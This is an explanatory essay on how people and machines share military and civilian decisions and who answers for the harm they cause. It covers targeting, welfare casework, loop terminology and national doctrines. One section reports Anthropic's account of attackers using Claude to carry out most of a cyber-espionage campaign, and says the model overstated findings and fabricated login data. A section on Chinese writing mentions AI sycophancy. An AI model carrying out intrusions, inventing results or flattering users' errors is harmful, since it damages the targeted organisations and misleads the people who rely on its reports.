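# Human-machine convergence in military and civilian decisions, and who answers for them

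## How people and machines came to share decisions

Human-machine convergence is the long-run shift from people making decisions with the help of tools to people and machines making them jointly. In armed forces, software picks possible targets out of surveillance video and an officer approves the strike. In a benefits office, software flags a claim and an official signs the letter. A person usually keeps the formal choice in both settings, but how much choice remains by the time a case reaches that person varies considerably between systems. When a joint decision harms someone, it can be hard to say who should answer for it.

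Human-machine convergence has no agreed definition, and several related terms overlap with it. A reviewer of an anthology on future war, writing for NDU Press (2025), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, used "convergence" to mean joining human qualities such as cunning and resilience with AI, quantum computing and neuroscience. Mick Ryan, an Australian general, used "integration" in *Integrating Humans and Machines* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) to cover robots, AI software and bodily augmentation, including brain implants. A contributor to the US Army's Protection Professional Bulletin found "human" and "machine" easy to define, but "integration" much less so. Iida (2022) reports in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* that Chinese military writers expect "human-machine collaborative decision making" to become normal, with AI and officers complementing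 each other in command. Engineers also write of human-machine "fusion".

"Teaming" is the most common label, and the most disputed. Adams, Shuford and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Machine Teaming 2030-2040*, a study by students at the US Army War College, found no published Pentagon definition of it. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) uses the term broadly, for any use of AI or autonomous systems alongside human operators and analysts, including software with no physical form. RUSI (2024), a British defence think tank, treats "collaboration" and "teaming" as separate terms. Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When?*, propose a much stricter definition, in which a real team needs two-way communication, roles that shift during the work, and a shared understanding of the task. On their account, a drone operator who uses image recognition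 to find a target for the artillery is using an advanced tool rather than working with a teammate. They argue that the term becomes meaningless if it covers every use of a machine.

That objection is fair, but few systems now in service would pass their test. A looser definition is more useful for asking who decides. Under this definition, a human-machine team is a set of people and AI systems that divide the steps of one task and depend on each other's output. Which steps the machine takes has to be settled case by case.

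### One decision in six steps

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted the work that a machine can take over into four classes, which a designer can automate to different extents: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. They also warned that handing one step to a machine changes the steps that people keep and can give them new coordination work.

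For joint decisions, it helps to split their third class into recommending and deciding, because so much software now recommends an action without formally choosing it. It also helps to add a review after the event, which gives a decision six steps: sense, analyse, recommend, decide, act and review.

In a hypothetical air strike, a drone films a road (sense). Image-recognition software marks one truck as a probable rocket launcher and links it to other reports (analyse). A planning program puts the truck on a target list, ranks it above others and proposes a munition (recommend). An officer judges whether the truck is a lawful target and whether the likely harm to civilians is acceptable, then approves or refuses the strike (decide). If it is approved, an aircrew releases the weapon (act). Afterwards, staff study the damage and, if civilians have died, investigators try to find out why (review).

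An invented welfare case follows the same steps. A benefits agency receives payroll data (sense). Its software compares the figures with the income a claimant declared and finds a gap (analyse), then proposes reducing the payment and demanding repayment (recommend). A caseworker accepts the proposal (decide), and the payment system applies the cut and sends a letter (act). The claimant objects that the payroll record belongs to somebody else, and a second official or a tribunal re-examines the case (review).

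A tribunal can restore the payment with arrears, though the claimant may have missed the rent in the meantime. Review cannot undo the bombing, so almost all the protection in that case has to come from the first four steps.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe a targeting cycle of four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. The phases overlap, run backwards and sometimes happen at once, and the decision to use force can begin in any of the first three. Even before an officer or caseworker sees a case, engineers have made part of the decision by defining a category of target or the sort of income gap that triggers an alert.

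### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the human role by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle that runs from sensing to acting. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, notes that the US Department of Defense sorts weapons this way, by what the operator does in selecting and engaging targets rather than by how sophisticated the technology is.

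With a human in the loop, a weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. This definition, from an early edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, includes "fire and forget" missiles, which need no guidance from the operator after launch. With a human on the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets while an operator watches and can halt it, according to the 2024 edition. With a human out of the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets after activation without further human intervention. The same three categories apply to the benefits office, where the action is a cut to a payment instead of an attack.

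| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Drone camera; payroll feed | Drone camera; payroll feed | Sensors on the weapon; payroll feed |
| Analyse | Software flags the truck or the income gap; an analyst or caseworker can check it | Software flags it; a supervisor can see the result | Software alone |
| Recommend | Software proposes the strike or the cut | The proposal takes effect unless someone objects | No proposal goes to anyone |
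| Decide | An officer approves the strike; a caseworker approves the cut | Software chooses; an operator or caseworker can veto the choice in the time available | Software chooses, within limits that people set beforehand |
| Act | An aircrew releases the weapon; the payment system applies the approved cut | The weapon fires or the system cuts the payment, unless someone stops it | The weapon fires or the system cuts the payment |
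| Review | Staff assess the damage; an official or tribunal hears the claimant | The same people, who must also ask whether the supervisor could have stepped in | The same people, who may be the first to look at the individual case |

People have a role in every column. Even when they are out of the loop, someone has switched the system on, chosen where to use it and set its limits, but has no say over the particular truck or claimant.

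The boundaries are less sharp than they look in the table. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* counted a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was too weak to make a practical difference. A weapon's classification can also depend on which part of its operation counts as the loop. *Principles into Practice*, a teaching text on military ethics, gives the example of a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and fires, after which the missile flies to a set volume of air, switches on its own radar and works out the interception. A human is in the loop if it includes the launch, but not if it covers only the final approach.

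US policy requires "human judgment over the use of force", not a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a commander can meet this requirement by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, grants that "human in the loop" has appeal as a simple picture of people among automated processes, but warns that it can offer false reassurance. The phrase describes a person's place in the process, but not whether a caseworker, for example, had two minutes or two hours to decide, or could open the payroll record.

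### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system sorts information or recommends an action and leaves the formal choice to a person. It can describe a situation by filtering and flagging reports, forecast events such as enemy troop movements, or recommend a target or a course of action. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

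Even a simple weapon can be autonomous. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, counts mines as crude autonomous weapons because a sensor reading sets them off and no person chooses the victim. More advanced weapons compare what their sensors detect with a "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly who or what the weapon will strike, or when. The definition excludes drones that only navigate by themselves and missiles that lock on to a target a person chose.

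Decision-support systems can be used in much more of the targeting cycle than autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons only in the execution phase, whereas decision-support systems may draw up target lists, suggest munitions, track people and assess damage. They cite an Israeli system, reportedly named "Where's Daddy?", that uses phone location data to alert operators when a chosen person arrives at a given place. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person acts on it. In principle that person is a safeguard, but how effective a safeguard depends on how readily people accept what the software proposes.

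The same machine can also change category when its mode is changed. The US Patriot air-defence missile system uses identical hardware in two modes. In manual mode, an operator orders the engagement of a target that the system has found. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the distinction has to depend on how a system is used, including the rules of engagement and the way commanders have configured it. That seems right, and it means that readers can rarely tell who made a decision from a system's name or brochure.

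### Four words that people confuse

Arguments over harm from joint decisions often go wrong because people use one word for four different ideas. Responsibility means properly bearing praise, blame or duty for an outcome. Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability means having to pay or be punished under the law, and it can exist without moral blame. Traceability is the technical ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output.

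A decision can be traceable, and someone can be liable for it, even when no one is to blame or held accountable. Suppose the claimant in the welfare case was right, and the payroll record did belong to a stranger. The agency's logs show the false match, the time of the alert and the caseworker's click, so the decision is traceable. A statute obliges the agency to repay the money whoever was at fault, so there is liability. But the caseworker had no access to the underlying record and no reason to doubt it, the programmers built what the contract specified, and the managers had tested the matching with reasonable care, so it is hard to find anyone who deserves blame. If no court, minister or auditor ever requires anyone at the agency to explain what happened, nobody has been accountable either. The claimant may then feel, with some reason, that no one has answered for the error, even though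 she has her money back and a full record of what happened.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, stresses that an audit trail is a forensic record, which provides evidence for holding a commander to account but does not itself hold anyone to account. He adds that software can leave a fuller record of what it considered and rejected than a tired officer under fire, whose reasoning has always been opaque too. This argument is stronger for systems that log their inputs and follow rules an investigator can read than for systems that learned their behaviour from data. Blanchard and Bruun note that few methods exist for evaluating when and how such learned systems might fail. A log may then show a system's inputs and outputs without making clear why one led to the other.

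A person can also be held accountable for an act they took no part in. Filler gives the example of a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin during a negligent collision. The navy still relieves her of command, because her job included building a crew that could sail safely while she slept. A machine cannot be held accountable in her place. As the ICRC told the United Nations in 2025, the law of armed conflict binds the humans who use a system, not the system.

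### From air defence to language models

Armed forces operated machines remotely long before machines took any part in decisions. The German military had remote-controlled boats in the First World War, and in the Second it had the Goliath, a small tracked vehicle packed with explosives. Both were tools that a person steered.

Air defence changed that, because an incoming missile leaves so little time to respond. Sari (2026) records that the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects warships, entered production in 1978 and service in 1980, and that it searches for and detects threats autonomously. Adams and colleagues class both the Patriot and weapons of the Phalanx type as having a human on the loop. This arrangement has been tolerable partly because the weapons are used in such a narrow setting. According to the ICRC, militaries typically use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles,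 radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and an operator who can intervene supervises almost all of these weapons in real time, with the exception of mines.

In 2017 the US Department of Defense launched Project Maven, whose software detects, categorises and flags objects in surveillance footage so that analysts know where to look first. The software does not fire weapons, and Rickli and colleagues place it somewhere between a tool and a collaborator. US forces later used Maven's descendant, the Maven Smart System, in the Iran war. In September 2021 the US Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, said that his service had for the first time used AI algorithms to recognise targets automatically in a "live operational kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Ukraine's armed forces came to rely on Delta, a decision-support system that combines information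 from many sources into one picture of the battlefield. Its use spread widely in 2023, according to RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, came into military planning at about the same time. By April 2023 the US Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting was using war games to test how they could help human planners, the Atlantic Council reports. The planners used the models to gather and connect information at several levels, from regional economics to the dynamics of one country, and refined possible courses of action with the results. An American company has since advertised a chatbot, supposedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war, that helps a user choose a munition for a target. In China, a laboratory at the People's Armed Police Engineering University built "Aiwu LLM+", which Defense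 One (2025) describes as combining language models with data analysis and a virtual assistant to plan tasks inside command software.

The US military is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems) inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In air defence, machines took over the last steps of a few very fast decisions, while the newer software handles the early steps of many slower ones. An officer can still refuse what the software proposes, but may never learn what it left out.

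### Who will decide, and who will answer

One dispute that follows from this history is about who will really decide. Ryan thought that humans were becoming the slowest element in military decision-making and that machines might take over tactical fighting while people moved up to policy, strategy and campaigns. Rickli and colleagues expect humans to remain the central actors in war for some time, if only because AI systems still fail in surprising ways. Others expect a lasting partnership that works better than either humans or machines alone. The six steps make the disagreement easier to test, since a person can nominally keep the fourth step after the first three have narrowed the options to one.

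The other dispute is about who answers for the harm a joint decision causes. Filler argues that the chain of command already settles this, and that any gap in accountability comes from what institutions choose or neglect to do, not from the technology. His critics doubt that anyone can fairly be blamed for an output they could neither foresee nor check. DiNapoli and others call instead for meaningful human control, which requires a person to understand and be able to direct a system well enough to answer for what it does.

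## The view that human-machine teams will decide information contests

An information contest is a struggle to know, decide and persuade better than an opponent. It covers intelligence, cyber operations and influence. One group of defence writers expects human-machine teams to settle these contests. They think the side that combines its people and software better will win, even if its rival's software is just as good.

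As US deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work gave this view an early and well-known form in his Third Offset Strategy, a plan to restore the American lead over rival powers in conventional war. In May 2016 he said AI and autonomy would bring "a new era of human-machine collaboration and combat teaming", according to DSIAC's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016). That September he told an Air Force audience that US forces needed "collaborative human-machine battle networks of even greater power", as *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016) records. A battle network is the linked sensors, command posts and weapons that a force uses to find and attack targets. Work added that the Pentagon wanted to strengthen and speed up human control of forces, not replace it, and was not building "Skynet", the machine intelligence of the *Terminator* films, Air & Space Forces Magazine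 reported.

*AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy*, a later work by Work, describes what the software would do at each stage. Sensors would recognise objects themselves instead of sending raw data to a processing centre. Analytical tools would help intelligence staff find patterns, and decision aids would draft courses of action for a commander to consider. Weapons would coordinate their attacks and pass on what they had detected of the enemy's defences. Each program would do one narrow task under human supervision. Work separately forecast that a war between great powers 20 to 25 years ahead would involve constant cyber attacks, and that the side with the cyber advantage would probably win.

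### From scarce attention to a winning pair

Work's case and later versions of it share a structure:

1. Sensors and networks produce more data than people can attend to.
2. Machines can handle that data at a speed and scale that people cannot match.
3. People supply the purpose and context that machines lack.
4. Each partner therefore makes up for the other's weakness, and the side with the better-organised pair wins.

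*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) is a policy guide from RUSI and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American non-profit organisation. It starts from the premise that attention is scarce, which few people would dispute. It advises armed forces to find the bottlenecks in their operations, give machines as much of that work as possible, and move people to tasks at the limit of what machines can do. An officer who no longer sorts reports can spend the time working out the enemy's plan. Automated staff work would also let a smaller headquarters control more forces.

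Work expects speed to bring the largest gain. His networks would make sense of data, share a common picture of the battlefield, develop plans and issue decisions faster than a rival's. The Third Offset required only that machines make "faster decisions as well as, or better than, humans". A network could meet that standard and still err as often as people do. If it made ten times as many decisions at that rate, it would make ten times as many mistakes, and people would have less time to catch each one.

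Hoffman (2025), reviewing the Air University anthology *Human, Machine, War*, makes a related complaint about Timothy Grayson's chapter. Grayson wants AI to accelerate decisions, and Hoffman replies that better information matters too. The anthology as a whole focuses less on speed. Its editors, Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie (2025), argue that success depends on how well human minds and technology interact. In a foreword, General James Rainey of the US Army writes that rapid adaptation "is leading to human-machine convergence". He wants machines to take over risk and routine work so that people can exercise judgement and decide when to use lethal force.

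In the second foreword, the historian Lawrence Freedman sums up what people add: "Machines can tell you how to fight wars but not why." He grants that AI suits missile defence, where the problem is narrow and the data plentiful, but argues that machines cannot define victory, judge which concessions are worth making or negotiate an alliance. He also says that influence campaigns and cyberattacks work only if their planners understand the societies they target. Kaushal and colleagues likewise think that people do better than machines at creative exploration and at tasks that depend on context.

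Of the three premises, technical progress threatens the one about people most. In *Exploring the Future Operating Environment 2035-50* (2024), SCSP, which also co-published the guide, considers a technology that outperforms humans at every task and expects "machine-leadership in all decisions" to follow. Freedman's point about purpose could still hold in that case, because a program that predicts a population's reactions better than any diplomat has no standing to choose a country's war aims. His point about knowing other societies might not hold, because a machine could acquire that skill.

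Even if people and machines have complementary strengths, a team of the two may not outperform both of its members, because the person has to know when to overrule the machine. Experiments are needed to show how often people do. The better team also does not always win. Freedman points out that poor training, a badly negotiated peace or a new enemy alliance can cancel a technical advantage. Kaushal and colleagues expect a weaker opponent to target the few operators on whom such a force depends, if necessary where they live.

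Communications are another weak point. Work argues that autonomous systems would help US forces keep fighting when an enemy jams their links. Freedman worries more about people who have come to rely on a system and are helpless when it fails. Both can be right. A drone with enough autonomy may carry on after losing its link, but its operator can no longer see or correct what it does, so the two stop working as a team when the machine has the most freedom to act.

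### Four futures for 2040

If both sides can buy similar technology, the argument has to rest on organisation. Kaushal and colleagues accept that Western forces will have no lasting technical lead over China in AI. Work thought that the first country to field his networks might gain "a decisive edge" in a major war, but he expected competitors to follow quickly because AI is a commercial technology. He wanted the Pentagon to be always working on "the offset after next".

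Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo (2023), in *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare*, explore what could go wrong inside the US military. They studied how armed forces took up earlier information technologies, then used their findings to write four short stories set in 2040. Each follows the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officer, on the way to work. The stories differ in whether the bureaucracy allows new kinds of unit and whether officers change their ideas about war.

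| Future | Bureaucracy | Ideas about war | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmented Development | Blocks innovators and keeps old formations | Some officers have new ideas | US Army's attempt to digitise in the 1990s |
| Wild Goose Chases | Pays for experiments and new units | Old ideas persist | French work on radar between the world wars |
| Stagnation | Resists change | Old ideas persist | Failed "death ray" projects; early drones that changed little |
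| Promise Fulfilled | Open to new organisations | Officers question received wisdom | British radar and air defence before 1940 |

In the first story, the services add algorithms to divisions and large staffs that have hardly changed since Napoleon. An Air Force colonel faces questioning because his experiment with drone swarms challenged the design of fighter squadrons. In *Part II: Wild Goose Chases* (2023), money is plentiful, but each service spends it perfecting the kind of battle it already prefers. The chairman in *Part III: Stagnation* (2023) has concluded that the "nerds" will never understand combat. He fondly remembers a marine who got past an automated sentry by holding a tortoise shell in front of his face.

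In *Part IV: Promise Fulfilled*, Cuomo, Jensen and Whyte (2023) imagine a hopeful scenario that is largely about an information contest. NATO uses AI to expose covert Russian soldiers, track militias and counter disinformation, leading Moscow to change its approach by 2035. The chairman in the scenario credits officers who insisted that AI serve a strategic need, and worries that a congratulatory report will make everyone complacent.

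These futures are stories, and their value as evidence depends on the historical cases behind them. The contrast between British and French radar suggests that two countries can explore the same invention and get very different results, but it is weaker evidence about AI in particular. In all four futures, success or failure depends on people and institutions, and in none does a military reorganise well and still find the technology disappointing.

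### Moving people above the decision cycle

John Murray, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University make a more specific proposal about who should do what. They set it out in two essays in August 2026, which give their own views rather than the university's. The essays are about "cognitive warfare", the contest over what people believe and how they decide, which has become a priority for American planners. According to *Building the Mental Golden Dome* (Davitch, 2026), the Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Concept treats cognitive advantage as a prerequisite for victory.

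*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) begins with the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting described by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. Boyd's followers usually try to complete the cycle faster than the enemy. The essay argues that speed is not enough when a decision concerns public opinion, because beliefs and rumours keep changing while the staff deliberate. A commander who relies on one early observation may act on a situation that no longer exists, but one who waits for a better picture may miss the chance to act. The essay's solution is "temporal synchronization", which means keeping the institution's understanding in step with the environment throughout the cycle.

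Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Part 2*, compare two arrangements. In the current one, machines collect and process data at the start of the cycle and carry out orders at the end, while people do everything in between. The institution checks its surroundings only between stages, so its information becomes outdated while people work through each stage.

Their alternative has four steps:

1. A commander states the aim and sets limits and criteria for action in advance.
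2. Within those limits, machines observe and interpret the environment continuously, while people supervise from above the cycle and can step in.
3. Control returns to a person at the decision point.
4. Machines carry out the decision and go on sampling the environment as they do so.

Suppose a false rumour spreads that foreign troops have poisoned a town's water. Under the current arrangement, software gathers posts at eight in the morning, analysts write an assessment, and the commander approves a public statement at two in the afternoon. By then people may be blaming somebody else. Under the proposal, the commander has already ruled out certain methods, such as impersonating residents. Software tracks the rumour and updates a draft statement minute by minute, and the commander approves a version that addresses what people in the town believe at that moment.

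People would be "on the loop" for most of the cycle and "in the loop" for the decision. Murray and colleagues admit that handing the decision to machines as well would achieve full synchronisation, but they reject this as "an unacceptable exchange" because it would give up accountability for the use of force.

That principle is clear, but it leaves much unsettled. The essay ties the human decision point to the use of force, and most actions in an influence campaign involve none, so it is unclear whether a person would have to approve each message, each theme or only the whole campaign. The commander would also decide with less first-hand knowledge than now, because machines would do the interpreting that human staff currently do. The proposal consists of two diagrams and an argument, and nobody has yet shown in a trial that it produces better decisions.

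An author in Small Wars Journal argues that in a war between militaries equipped with artificial general intelligence, the side that slows down to let people intervene will lose its forces, though he too would leave the decision to start such a war with humans. He assumes machines far more capable than the ones Work had in mind. In a contest over opinion, where effects take hours or weeks, a pause of a few minutes seems acceptable.

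### Hybrid command in Chinese military writing

Chinese strategists have developed a similar idea, which they call "intelligentized" warfare. They see it as the successor to "informatized" warfare, which centred on networks and data. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) dates the idea's entry into doctrine to the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a text from China's National Defense University. That edition presents machine intelligence and human-machine collaboration as the means to gain decision advantage. Two years earlier, an article in the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had called human-machine cooperation the "typical style" of intelligentized operations (translated in Kania, 2021).

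PLA theorists expect the contest to move into a "cognitive space" of complex thinking and effective decisions, according to *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, a study by the American defence think tank CSBA. The theorists write that the side that better combines human creativity with machine calculation will have the decisive edge. They also use Work's phrase, "algorithmic warfare".

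This agreement is weaker evidence for the theory than independent confirmation would be, because the PLA's early thinking on AI drew on close study of the Third Offset, as The Strategy Bridge's *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* explains. Both sides could therefore be making the same mistake.

The Chinese version divides command differently. CNA (2021), an American research organisation, found that most Chinese writers would keep humans in charge at the strategic level but give them only limited control of machines in tactical fighting. Many of them also draw on Marxist and Maoist teaching that people remain the decisive factor in war. Part of the Chinese case for human primacy is therefore ideological, whereas Murray and colleagues keep a person at the decision point for accountability.

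Chinese sources do address accountability. On New Year's Eve 2024 the *PLA Daily* argued that AI should enhance human agency rather than replace it and "must remain a tool guided by human judgment", partly to ensure accountability, as reported in The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). The newspaper recommended that commanders plan and AI execute under human oversight, according to Millennium Post's *AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). But a newspaper article does not bind commanders, and this one is in tension with the looser tactical control that CNA describes.

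The two countries also disagree about what good organisation looks like. CSBA reports that Chinese theorists hope collaboration with machines will improve the PLA's centralised decision-making. Kaushal and colleagues instead see an advantage in the trust that British and American forces place in junior personnel to adapt, which they think authoritarian states will struggle to copy. If the better-organised human-machine team wins, the outcome depends largely on which approach is better, but no two such forces have fought a war that would test this.

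### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a real division of labour between human attackers and an AI model. The attackers misused Anthropic's own model, Claude, in an operation against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

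Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". The operators chose the targets, approved the move from surveying a network to breaking into it, authorised further access and decided which data to take. In one example in Anthropic's full report, the model worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. In another, the model worked for two to six hours and the human review took five to twenty minutes.

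The software did nearly all the work, but much more of the outcome depended on people, who chose the victims and could have stopped at each approval. Murray and colleagues later proposed a similar arrangement, in which operators set the aim, leave the fast work to machines and return at a few decision points. Evidently, a process can include an accountable human decision point even when its purpose is criminal and the review is very brief.

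The operators also had to check the model's output. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, including login details that did not work. Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. As Anthropic describes it, the campaign supports the claims that machines add speed and scale and that people still contribute something. It does not establish that human-machine teams win, because most of the attempted intrusions apparently failed and Anthropic does not measure the campaign against one run by people alone. The defenders were also a human-machine team, since Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the evidence.

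Security researchers soon questioned the account. Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that would let others recognise the attack, according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, did not believe that the attackers could get results from AI models that nobody else could. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a US senator alarmed by the news that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* describes other researchers' doubts that AI agents could manage multi-step tasks without human input,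 or automate attacks much better than existing tools. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking.

Anthropic corrected one figure the day after publication. It had written that the AI made thousands of requests per second, but the AI made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

The doubts about capability concerned the models of late 2025 and may not apply to later ones. The lack of published evidence is a more lasting problem. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is Anthropic's estimate, based on its own records of its own product. The company could see only what passed through Claude, so its estimate of human effort may leave out work that the operators did elsewhere. The broad pattern of long machine runs and short human approvals is plausible, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

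### What a team can count

Peter Layton accepts that human-machine teams will change war, but doubts that the change will always benefit the side that adopts them. In his commentary for RUSI, he argues that such teams favour what can be counted. Data analysis needs quantities, so a staff that relies on it will tend to frame its choices in quantitative terms.

Layton applies this to two ways of fighting. Manoeuvre warfare tries to surprise enemy commanders and break their will to resist, which takes psychological judgement that Layton thinks only people have. Positional warfare draws the enemy into attacking strong defences and wears down troops and equipment faster than the enemy can replace them, and software can model those losses. If both sides rely on decision-support systems, he expects them to move towards positional warfare without choosing to, and the front to stagnate.

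Layton's examples are suggestive at best. The war in Ukraine became more positional in 2023, when Ukrainian forces widely adopted the Delta system, but Layton calls a connection "conceivable, but unprovable". In Gaza, the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to identify people with suspected links to Hamas. Junior fighters, who were easier to find than senior commanders but mattered less strategically, came to dominate the target lists. That fits his theory, but it would also fit a deliberate policy of striking as many fighters as possible.

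The preference for numbers is also older than AI. A Carnegie Endowment study (2025) traces the foundations of this calculating model of war to before the digital computer, and suggests that computing may only have accelerated existing preferences. Wherever the preference came from, Layton's remedy is for designers to choose deliberately how much weight the human and the machine receive in each type of decision.

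His warning may apply even more strongly to influence than to ground combat. A military can count destroyed tanks, but cognitive warfare has no consistent definition, and Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare*, argue that existing approaches make it hard to tell when one side has gained an advantage. A team can measure how many posts it published, how many accounts it reached and how quickly it responded. If its software is optimized for those numbers, the team may improve all of them without changing the beliefs of the people it hopes to persuade.

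## The views that one partner will come to dominate

Writers who expect human-machine teams to win assume that each partner will keep supplying something the other lacks. Others doubt that this balance can last. Some of these doubters think machines will become so fast and capable that people will take direction from them or drop out altogether, while others think better machines will make human judgement more important. Both camps expect software to take over much more of the work, but they disagree about whether the part left to people will still determine the outcome.

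### Wars too fast to follow

Elsa Kania, an American analyst of China's armed forces, gave the first camp one of its best-known terms in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). She reported that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) foresaw a "singularity" on the battlefield, the point at which human cognition can no longer keep pace with the speed of decisions and combat. This was a forecast by some officers, not official doctrine. Kania added that the PLA probably worried about controlling its systems, but might still be less averse to taking humans out of the loop if that brought an advantage.

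Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, now uses the term himself. CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025) summarises his view that armed forces are heading for a tipping point, after which AI replaces people in much of the military and war becomes too fast for them to follow.

Machines could take over military decisions without anyone intending it. Suppose one side automates the analysis of its drone footage. Human approval then becomes the slowest step, so its rival automates approval for a few urgent kinds of target. The first side does the same to keep up, then widens the list. Each change is a reasonable response to the last one, but together they take the decision away from people.

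John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the founder of the AI company SparkCognition, expect a kind of war they call "hyperwar", with "the minimization of human decision-making in the vast majority of processes" that war has traditionally required. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017) describes the scenes in their original article, where swarms of weapons on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace sense, decide and attack without waiting for people. According to the research company NSI's summary of a 2021 Pentagon seminar, the speakers expected the time needed to complete the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) to fall to near zero.

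In *AI Will Change War*, Allen and Husain (2021) also urged the United States to adopt "safer, more explainable" systems. That advice is in tension with the forecast, because people can use an explanation only if they have time to read it.

The war with Iran in 2026 gave the forecast some support. US Central Command claimed that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with help from AI, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. That averages one target every 86 seconds or less. But many staffs work in parallel, and planners can prepare targets long before a war begins, so the average does not measure how long any officer spent on a strike.

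Chinese military writing now expresses both enthusiasm and doubt about AI. After the Iran campaign, the *PLA Daily* declared that AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point" and urged faster adoption (Liu, *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*). The same newspaper has warned of "AI sycophancy", the tendency of models to endorse a user's errors (Liu, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) concluded that outsiders cannot accurately measure how much AI the PLA has built into its forces.

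Ben Zweibelson takes the idea furthest. In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023), he describes operators moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and then "falling off the loop", as they lag behind systems that work faster than human biology allows. The title comes from Elon Musk's remark that human speech will sound to a computer like slow whale song. The paper is a thought piece about the next century, and Zweibelson did not expect the largest changes within a decade or two. It is useful for showing where the reasoning leads, but it provides little evidence that armed forces will develop this way.

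### Minotaurs and centaurs

In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke (2023) also argue that machines could come to lead, but they start from what machines do badly rather than from their speed. Scharre had popularised the "centaur", in which a human head directs a powerful animal body, as an image of the human-machine team. Sparrow and Henschke expect many future teams to resemble a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body, with AI directing and people carrying out its instructions.

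Their argument is that software has advanced faster at cognitive work, such as tracking many units and planning their movements, than robots have at physical work, such as climbing through rubble, searching a house or handling a prisoner. An army fighting on land may therefore need people for physical work long after software has become the better tactical planner. The software might instruct a soldier to move to a particular doorway, with no time for the soldier to ask why.

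Of the six steps of a joint decision, people would keep "act" and lose "decide", the reverse of the usual assumption in debates about autonomous weapons. Officers might also feel moral pressure to accept the arrangement. If units that followed the software lost fewer soldiers, a commander who overruled it would have to justify the extra deaths.

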